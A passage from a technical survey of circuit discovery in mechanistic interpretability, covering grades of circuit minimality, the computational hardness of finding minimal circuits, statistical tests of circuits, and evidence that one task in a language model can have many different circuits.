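Each grade implies the ones above it, as long as the empty circuit fails the test. The weakest grade comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025).

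Researchers who call a circuit minimal often mean something close to local minimality. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for shared standards in the field, describes this condition as requiring that removing any one component make the circuit match the model less well. This version has no threshold, so even a tiny worsening counts.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the grades with a network of six nodes. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1, and it combines its nodes with XOR (written $\oplus$), an operation that gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they are the same. The nodes are

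$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$. The whole network therefore outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input when the removed nodes are set to 0.

| Circuit | Output after removing one node | Strongest grade |
|---|---|---|
| All six nodes | Without $v_6$: still $x_2$. Without $v_1$: 0 | Quasi-minimal |
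| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$ | Without $v_1$: 0. Without $v_2$ or $v_3$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Without $v_4$ or $v_5$: $x_1$ | Locally minimal |
| $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Without $v_1$: 0. Without $v_2$ or $v_3$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | Locally minimal |
| $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | Without $v_2$: $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Without $v_4$: $x_1$ | Subset-minimal |
| $\{v_1\}$ | Without $v_1$: 0 | Cardinally minimal |

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is not subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which outputs $x_2$ by itself. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is subset-minimal, but it is not the smallest circuit, because $\{v_1\}$ has one fewer node.

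Hadad and colleagues mistakenly give $\{v_1, \ldots, v_5\}$ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, the weakest grade, with $v_1$ as its single essential node. Removing $v_2$ alone changes the output, because nothing is left to cancel $v_3$. Removing nodes leaves the output unchanged only if they XOR to 0, and $v_6$ is the only single node that does. The full network is a correct example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal.

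Of the 64 subsets of the nodes, 16 are faithful. Eight of those contain $v_6$ and are only quasi-minimal. The other eight are locally minimal, five of them are also subset-minimal, and one is cardinally minimal. So even in this tiny network, a researcher who reports a locally minimal circuit could have found any of the eight, which range in size from one node to five.

The circuits $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1\}$ have no node in common. One reads $x_2$ directly, and the other computes it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. Neither circuit works if a node is removed, so showing that a circuit is irreducible does not show that it is the only one.

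These grades also conflict with the criterion from Wang and colleagues. Their toy example is a model with two identical chains of components, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. They count the two chains together as minimal, because each component matters once the other chain is gone. Under the four grades, the same circuit is not even quasi-minimal, because removing any one component leaves the other chain working. Circuits that include a model's backups will therefore tend to fail the four grades.

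### How many tests each grade takes

Quasi-minimality is the grade that takes the least computation to reach. Adolfi and colleagues' algorithm puts the model's parts in some order and ablates the first half. If what remains is faithful, it ablates more of the list, and if not, it ablates less, halving the range each time. It stops at a point where what remains is faithful after ablating the first $k$ parts but not after ablating one more. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take 15 tests.

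Ranking edges by their EAP-IG scores and taking the smallest top-ranked set that reaches 80% faithfulness produces a circuit of this kind. Removing its lowest-ranked edge lowers faithfulness below 80%, but the search provides no evidence that any of the other edges are necessary.

A greedy pass tests the parts one at a time and permanently removes each one that the circuit can do without. ACDC works in much the same way. The pass takes one test per part, or 32,491 tests for GPT-2 small. At some point during the pass, the circuit is certain to be quasi-minimal. The final circuit may still contain removable parts, because a part that was necessary early in the pass can become unnecessary after later removals. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes only one part, and the number of tests grows with the square of the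 number of parts, reaching about 528 million for GPT-2 small.

On the six-node network, the binary search returns all six nodes if it takes them in numerical order. It first tries removing $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, which breaks the circuit. It then tries removing only $v_1$, which also breaks it, and stops. The greedy pass removes only $v_6$, whatever order it uses and however often it repeats, so it returns five nodes although one is enough.

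The same thing can happen with ordinary neurons. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For inputs between 0 and 1, removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so a greedy pass keeps them all. Removing both ReLU terms together changes nothing. Language models also contain parts that work against each other, such as the name-movers and negative name-movers in IOI, although those do not cancel exactly.

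Checking for subset-minimality directly means testing every subset of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, and the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for the greater-than task has about $3 \times 10^{20}$. Exhaustive checks are therefore practical only for very small circuits, which is one reason to train models that have such circuits.

### When a greedy pass is enough

A single greedy pass does guarantee subset-minimality if the faithfulness test is what Hadad and colleagues call monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the pass ended with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Then $C$ has some part that the smaller circuit lacks. When the pass tried removing that part, the remainder still contained the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity the remainder was faithful and the pass would have removed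 the part. This contradicts the part being in $C$, so no such smaller circuit exists. Similar reasoning shows that every locally minimal circuit is subset-minimal when the test is monotonic.

The XOR network breaks this condition, because $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ is not. The usual tests on language models can break it too, because adding a negative name-mover to a faithful IOI circuit lowers the logit difference and may push it below the threshold.

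Hadad and colleagues prove that a much stricter test is monotonic. It requires the circuit to stay close to the model for every input in a continuous region, and for every value that the ablated parts could take on inputs from a region at least as large. Adding a part to a circuit that passes fixes that part at its normal value, which the test has already covered, so the larger circuit must also pass. The proof also assumes that if different parts take certain values on different inputs, a single input could produce all those values together. Networks with several layers generally do not satisfy this assumption, because later layers depend on earlier ones.

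Even with a monotonic test, the result depends on the order in which the pass tries to remove parts. For example, in a model with three parts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, a circuit might be faithful if it contains either $c$ or both $a$ and $b$. A pass that starts with $c$ removes it and then has to keep $a$ and $b$. The resulting circuit is subset-minimal, but it has two parts, and $c$ alone would also be faithful.

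Blocking sets provide a way to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the three-part model, $\{a, c\}$ is a blocking set because removing both parts leaves only $b$, which is not faithful on its own. Another is $\{b, c\}$. When the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. Here that collection is $\{c\}$, because $c$ belongs to both sets.

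Finding every blocking set is usually impractical, so the algorithm starts with the smallest ones. At each stage, it computes the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far. The size of this collection is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the collection passes the faithfulness test, no smaller faithful circuit exists.

Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on small vision models that classified handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, or helped steer aircraft on the ground. The parts were individual neurons in the digit classifier and filters (units that detect a local visual pattern) in the other models. With blocking sets of up to three parts, some circuits from the greedy pass matched the lower bound on size, which proves they were as small as possible. The binary search finished fastest but produced larger circuits.

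They also compared circuits that were faithful on sampled inputs with circuits that verification software had proved faithful across a whole region of inputs. For the digits, the circuits tested by sampling averaged 12.6 neurons and the proved ones 15.8, but only 19% of those tested by sampling were faithful across the whole region. A circuit can therefore look smaller because the test of faithfulness was weaker. The proofs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling, and the software cannot yet handle large language models.

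### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

Better algorithms may not solve this problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several versions of circuit discovery are NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, which consist entirely of the kind of layers found in a transformer's MLP blocks. They treated single neurons as the parts of a circuit. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

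| Problem | Faithful on one input | Faithful on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find any subset-minimal circuit | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a circuit that must be faithful on all inputs can't be, since there may be far too many inputs to try.

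Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network's depth is limited. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Counting the faithful circuits in a network is also intractable, so there is no general way to tell whether a search is likely to find a good one.

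Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the uneven record of circuit discovery. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can have many unnecessary parts and can match the model on the test prompts but not on others.

This explanation is plausible, but the theorems concern the worst case. They show that some networks are hard to analyse, and trained language models might not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is largely that existing methods return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, which could also mean that the methods are poor. The theorems also require a circuit to match the model's output exactly, while researchers usually accept a close match. Finally,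 the theorems apply to neurons, so they are relevant to neuron-level circuits in transformers but don't establish that circuits of attention heads are equally hard to find.

Greedy search can still be useful despite the open entry in the table. If a faithfulness test is monotonic and takes little compute, one pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. The problem becomes hard when the circuit must also be small. Adolfi and colleagues say their findings should not discourage people. The NP-complete versions can be translated into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist, and checking how robust a model is to removals from a given group of neurons is feasible when the group is small.

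### Comparing each edge with an irrelevant one

All four grades depend on a threshold that separates faithful circuits from unfaithful ones, and the criterion from Wang and colleagues needs a cut-off for what counts as a large change. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the cut-off with a statistical comparison. They measured the effect of removing an edge $e$ as the average change in the task score $s$ across prompts $x$ with correct answers $y$:

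$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|$$

To find out how large $\delta$ is for an edge that does nothing useful, they added a random path from input to output to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits. They counted an edge in the original circuit as necessary if its effect was larger than 90% of these random effects. The circuit failed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that some edge fell short. Because testing many edges produces some failures by chance, they divided the permitted 5% error rate by the number of edges tested.

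This test is a statistical version of local minimality, since it removes one edge at a time. The edges of backup heads would probably fail it, because the name-mover heads are still in place when those edges are removed.

Shi and colleagues applied this test and two others to six circuits from earlier work. Equivalence requires the circuit to score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts (40% to 60%). Independence requires that the model's scores with the circuit ablated have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.

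| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of "x" characters | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small trained transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small trained transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
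| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit that matched the model closely but always scored slightly lower would fail the equivalence test, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing any of the three tests means only that the test did not detect a fault, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss one.

The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without reducing faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, its faithfulness alternately fell and rose, which is direct evidence that the test is not monotonic for this circuit. They suggest that heads such as the negative name-movers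 are responsible.

Even the docstring circuit, which passed the minimality test, could lose a few edges without harm. Removing a random edge from that small model has almost no effect, so an edge in the circuit needs only a tiny effect to pass. The test can therefore show that an edge does more than an irrelevant one, but not that it matters for the task.

The IOI and greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small both failed on minimality, while both circuits from smaller trained transformers passed. This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the tasks differ as well. The two GPT-2 small circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which suggests that they are not arbitrary.

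### What greedy search at a fixed threshold can establish

Many published circuits come from one greedy pass with a threshold chosen in advance. If the threshold limits the circuit's total distance from the model, the circuit is faithful to within that limit for the prompts, metric and type of ablation used. ACDC's threshold doesn't ensure this, because it limits only the increase caused by each removal. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would accept thirty removals that each raise the KL divergence by 0.04, for a total increase of 1.2. Researchers therefore have to measure the circuit's faithfulness afterwards.

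Each remaining part was necessary when the pass tested it. To claim that each is still necessary in the final circuit, the researcher has to repeat the pass until it removes nothing. The circuit is then locally minimal, but it may still contain groups of parts that cancel each other out, as in the XOR network.

The opposite problem arises when many parts each do a little of the same job. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads record the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. The top twenty together carry between 64% and 92% of the effect, but no single head carries more than 5%, so every one of them would look unnecessary if tested alone against a 6% cut-off.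 Ablating six of the heads they had named did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers.

A limit on the total loss would keep some of these heads, but which ones would depend on the order in which the pass considered them. Suppose that twenty heads each contribute 4% and the limit is a loss of 20%. The pass removes the first five heads and keeps the other fifteen. Run in the opposite order, it keeps a different fifteen, and the two circuits share only ten heads. Both circuits are subset-minimal and have the smallest possible number of heads. Gao and Gao avoid this problem by describing such a group through the direction in the residual stream that its heads write to or read from, instead of listing the essential members.

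This affects comparisons between models. If two models of different sizes both have twenty such heads, greedy search could return circuits with very little overlap in which heads fill each role, even though the models do the same thing. Running the search in several orders on one model shows how much disagreement to expect from the search itself.

The size of a circuit found by greedy search is also only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. If a search keeps 50 edges in a small model and 200 in a large one, the large model might contain a faithful circuit of 40 edges that the search missed. Showing that the large model needs more edges would also require a lower bound. Blocking sets provide such bounds, but Hadad and colleagues have computed them only for small vision models.

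## Different circuits that perform the same task in one model

The six-node network in the previous section has two irreducible circuits with no node in common, but Hadad and colleagues designed it to show that this can happen. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same thing in networks that had learned their task. They kept the networks small enough to check every possible circuit, which is impossible in a language model.

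### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit as a standalone network, with all other neurons and connections deleted. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

They then counted the ways of reading each circuit as a set of logic gates. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", or as an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each. Méloux and colleagues also took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

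The 85 circuits probably contain fewer than 85 separate routes through the network, because several may be the same route with different idle parts, as in the six-node network. The competing interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss, because they assign different computations to the same neurons.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations per network from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four functions. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, which might limit how many circuits each task has. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone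 contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues think an explanation can be valuable without being the only one, if it predicts a network's behaviour or allows people to control it. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, because a completely different circuit may have just one more node.

### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, made a similar argument about language models, mainly GPT-2 small. Their search method, DiscoGP, trains a mask over the edges, as edge pruning does, but sets the removed edges to zero instead of giving them values from a corrupted prompt. The circuit therefore has to work without any signal from the rest of the model. The training penalises wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits whose removal doesn't stop the model from doing the task.

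To find a second circuit, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing the edges $R$ of the first:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $N$ is the number of edges in the model's graph, and $p_e$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the search adjusts for each edge $e$. The closer $p_e$ is to 1, the more likely the search is to keep the edge. An edge can still appear in both circuits if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty.

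The two IOI circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the correct name above the incorrect one in 100% of sentences. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. For the docstring task and several grammar tests, the overlap was 5% to 11%. When Chen and colleagues left out the penalty and changed only the random starting point, two IOI circuits overlapped by 18.5%.

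The circuits differ mainly in how they connect components, and much less in which components they use. Each IOI circuit uses a small fraction of the model's edges but includes about 70% of its attention heads and MLP blocks. The two sets of components overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The IOI circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20, so the researchers concluded that the circuits do not converge on a common core. Appearing in all 20 is a strict requirement, though, because an edge that each run has a 90% chance of selecting would meet it only 12% of the time. If the runs had selected edges at random, we would expect almost none to appear in all 20. The 11 edges also reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, so they look like a core.

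### Whether the intact model uses these circuits

An optimiser that can switch more than 32,000 edges on or off might assemble a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is removed. Zero ablation makes this more likely, because it gives the remaining components inputs unlike any they receive in normal use. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are active during normal operation, but their controls give mixed evidence.

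In one control, removing the first IOI circuit and keeping everything else lowered accuracy to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This shows that the circuit contains edges the model needs, though the training had rewarded this outcome. The result also counts against the two circuits being independent routes, because the remaining model could not do the task even though it kept 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the second circuit depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or zeroing the first circuit disrupts components that both use.

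Other controls change the search method. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, varying only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. They also ran edge pruning with two targets, one that rewards the correct name and one that rewards matching the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The table gives the IOI results.

| Method | Removed edges carry | Target | Average edges | Edges in every run | Average accuracy |
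|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Zero | Correct name | 929 | 11 | 99.6% |
| DiscoGP without penalty | Zero | Correct name | 987 | 20 | 99.95% |
| ACDC | Zero | All probabilities | 2,195 | 302 | 87.5% |
| ACDC | Corrupted values | All probabilities | 353 | 174 | 90.8% |
| Edge pruning | Corrupted values | Correct name | 320 | 35 | 98.7% |
| Edge pruning | Corrupted values | All probabilities | 499 | 226 | 97.0% |

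The number of edges found in every run depends on how many runs there are, so rows should be compared only within the same method. With ACDC, switching from zeros to corrupted values raised the share of an average circuit's edges found in every run from 14% to 49%. With edge pruning, switching the target from the correct name to all probabilities raised it from 11% to 45%. Chen and colleagues treat this second increase as only apparent stability. But a circuit that just has to rank two names correctly can do so in ways that the model does not, and a stricter target should exclude some of these circuits. Even under the stricter settings, half or more of an average circuit's edges are missing from at least one other run.

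Running the same search on a model with random weights, as a control, could settle more of this. If DiscoGP found accurate circuits there too, we could learn little from its results on GPT-2 small about what training had put in the model. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test. They did repeat the 20-run experiment on Pythia-160M, where the IOI circuits were about twice as large and averaged only 80% accuracy.

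### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that still worked. They found a chain of three edges with 86.7% accuracy:

1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10)
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

The chain has no edge into the head's query or key, so both inputs are zero and the head should attend equally to every token. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name-mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The sentence contains "John" twice and "Mary" once, so equal attention would lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, negative name-movers attend mostly to "Mary" and so lower the logit of the right answer. This account is an inference from the wiring, and Chen and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, the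 three-edge circuit gets the answer by a mechanism that the intact model does not use.

Removing any one of the three edges from the intact model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model does not need the chain. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, well below chance. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the further drop must involve other routes that use the same edges. Chen and colleagues don't explain this drop. It is surprising because the model lost only 5% of its logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers.

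When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search found no IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names, and they concluded that no single edge is essential. But splitting the task also makes it easier. If every sentence follows the pattern "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the second name, and a circuit does not have to detect which name occurs twice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for pairs of tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not. Circuits for the two halves of IOI therefore don't show that a circuit can perform the full task without the three edges.

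### The argument from counting subsets

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume that the effects of a model's removable parts on the logits add up. Each part's effect is then a list of $D$ numbers, one for each relevant logit in each prompt, and a circuit's total effect is the sum of its parts' lists.

Suppose the model has $n$ removable parts, a circuit keeps $s$ of them, and no single effect is larger than $B$. Every total then lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of width $\delta$ for each of the $D$ numbers gives a grid with at most

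$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

cells. If there are more circuits than cells, so that

$$\binom{n}{s} > K,$$

two different circuits must fall into the same cell, and their totals differ by at most $\delta$ on every number. A stricter inequality guarantees that some such pair has little overlap. If the logits of both circuits are also close enough to the model's, relative to the gap between its top two answers, both circuits give the same answers as the model.

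The counting step shows only that two circuits are close to each other, and two equally bad circuits could share a cell. Chen and colleagues assume closeness to the full model separately, so the theorem does not prove that the circuits are faithful. The assumption that effects add up is also doubtful when a search zeroes 97% of the edges, because this changes what the remaining components compute.

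The inequality is also hard to satisfy. In the proof, the removable parts are the outputs of heads and MLP blocks. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, which form at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ circuits of any one size. If each of the $D$ numbers is divided into 100 steps, circuits outnumber cells only when $D$ is 22 or less, which is enough for two logits on 11 prompts. Counting all 32,491 edges as separate parts would allow several hundred prompts. The argument makes it plausible that large models have many near-equivalent circuits, but it doesn't prove that any particular model does.

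### Copying common and rare words

Two circuits can also look different because researchers found them with different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model reads a sequence of random words that includes A B C D and later repeats A B C, and it has to predict D. The rule is the same for any words, so the researchers could choose words that were common or rare in the model's training data without changing the task.

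The five conditions were four bands of word frequency and a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency. Running ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits. The table gives the Jaccard index for overlap between circuits within each model. The last column gives the accuracy of the strict core (the edges that appear in all five conditions) as a share of the full circuit's accuracy.

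| Model | Edges in the graph | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. The edges alone might suggest that the models copy rare and common words with partly different mechanisms.

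The circuits' behaviour does not support this conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the strict core, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. In the other models, 81% to 96% transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

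Bayat Makou and colleagues define the tested edges as those found in only one condition, but they also report that such edges add almost nothing, and the gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The tested edges were therefore probably all of a circuit's edges outside the core. Under either definition, the edges selected for one band were useful for all bands.

A looser core of edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The looser core includes the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition can therefore make a shared mechanism seem to disappear as models grow, even though a majority rule still recovers it.

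In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands transferred better to the two more common bands (scoring 92.1%) than the reverse (71.7%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, fits this explanation. In that set, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, though 94% to 99% of the benefit still transferred.

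The researchers also tested transfer in a case where it should fail, since a test that never failed would be uninformative. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model copies a token from the prompt. Under the other, it looks up only the last token in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and memorisation on MLP blocks. In these six models, the overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this clearly separated.

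The evaluation method can hide these differences between circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the strict core this way, its accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points, from about 12% to 97%, in Pythia-1.4B. The extra accuracy comes from edges that the search did not select. Using this method to compare model sizes would greatly overstate how complete the core is in the largest model.

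### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Some interpretability researchers identify a group of neurons and show that changing them changes the model's answer. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. He selected 12 neurons at a time, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

Yavuz's main questions were two-step ones, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct answer is Scar. He ran the model on the easier question of who the main character is, and copied the values of the 12 neurons into the run on the full question. This made the model favour the intermediate answer over the correct one in 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma 3 1B. Changing 12 random neurons never had this effect. For the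 Lion King question, four of the 12 neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

For 3 of the 10 questions where the full group of neurons worked in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma, Yavuz found two subsets that shared no neurons and each flipped the answer. He found such pairs for 13 of the 15 questions where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits and 4 of the 13 where it led by more, but he chose that cutoff after looking at some of the data.

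Separate subsets can each change an answer without being separate circuits that each produce it. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 4, any five neurons flip the answer, and many pairs of such groups share no neurons. If the lead is 8, flipping it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap. No neuron in this example is a backup for another. The neurons in Yavuz's experiments behaved roughly like this, since the sum of their individual effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.84 to 0.90). His results therefore show that a named group is rarely the only one that matters, but they are weak evidence of redundant mechanisms.

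In a separate experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The group also passed other common checks, as its effects carried over to reworded questions and zeroing it reduced the lead by 24% on ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values regardless of the country, so they supplied a constant signal that the model needed but no detectable information about the question. The comparison with random neurons could not reveal this because it only tests whether a group matters.

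### Redundancy, search noise and multiple descriptions

Different circuits for one task can reflect redundancy in the model, and the backup name-movers in IOI are a clear example. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar kind of self-repair, which they called the Hydra effect, where later layers compensate for an ablated one. Redundant parts can also all be active at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Dutta and colleagues (2024) in which several parallel pathways in Llama 2 7B write the same answer while the model reasons step by step.

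Noise in the search produces different circuits even if the model has only one mechanism. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC just by changing the order in which it tested the heads. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same band, although each circuit performed equally well on the others' test data. Keeping only the edges that most runs select reduces this variation, but it won't remove a real second mechanism if most runs find both.

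Several accurate descriptions can also fit one mechanism. The competing AND and OR readings of Méloux and colleagues' networks arise this way, without noise in the search. The shared core and broad transfer between bands suggest that many of Pythia's copying circuits are different lists of edges for the same computation.

Telling redundancy apart from multiple descriptions requires ablating the circuits separately and together. If a model has two independent routes, it should still do the task when either is missing and fail when both are. Existing results do not fit that pattern, since removing any one of the 75 copying circuits from its Pythia model reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, and removing one of Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits reduced it to chance. The evidence so far favours a shared core with interchangeable components around it over complete, independent circuits. Bayat Makou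 and colleagues consider search noise and multiple descriptions well supported by their data, and redundancy in the model consistent with the data but unproven.

The overlap between repeated searches on one model is the baseline for comparisons between models, and it changes with model size. The overlap within a band falls from 0.446 in Pythia-410M to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B, which has a graph of the same size. It also falls from 0.589 in Pythia-160M to 0.478 in Pythia-1B, which has a slightly smaller graph. ACDC's threshold differed between these models, which may explain part of the drop. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five searches per condition for models with a billion parameters or more, but they ran only three because their 75 copying circuits had already taken about 736 hours of processor time.

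## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

Two circuits found in the same model are subsets of the same list of edges, so researchers can count how many edges they share. This doesn't work for models of different sizes, which have no common list. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16, so researchers can't use a head's number in one to find its counterpart in the other.

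Matching heads by number fails even for models of the same size. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, would change their numbers but not the model's output, because the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore sees no reason to expect matching head numbers even in models with the same design and training data. A claim that two models share a mechanism needs other evidence, such as what the parts do, how they connect or what information they carry.

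### Four standards of sameness

The table lists four standards, roughly from weakest to strongest, using IOI as the example.

| Standard | What it claims for IOI | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Both circuits choose the name that occurs once | Prompts on which only one of them chooses correctly |
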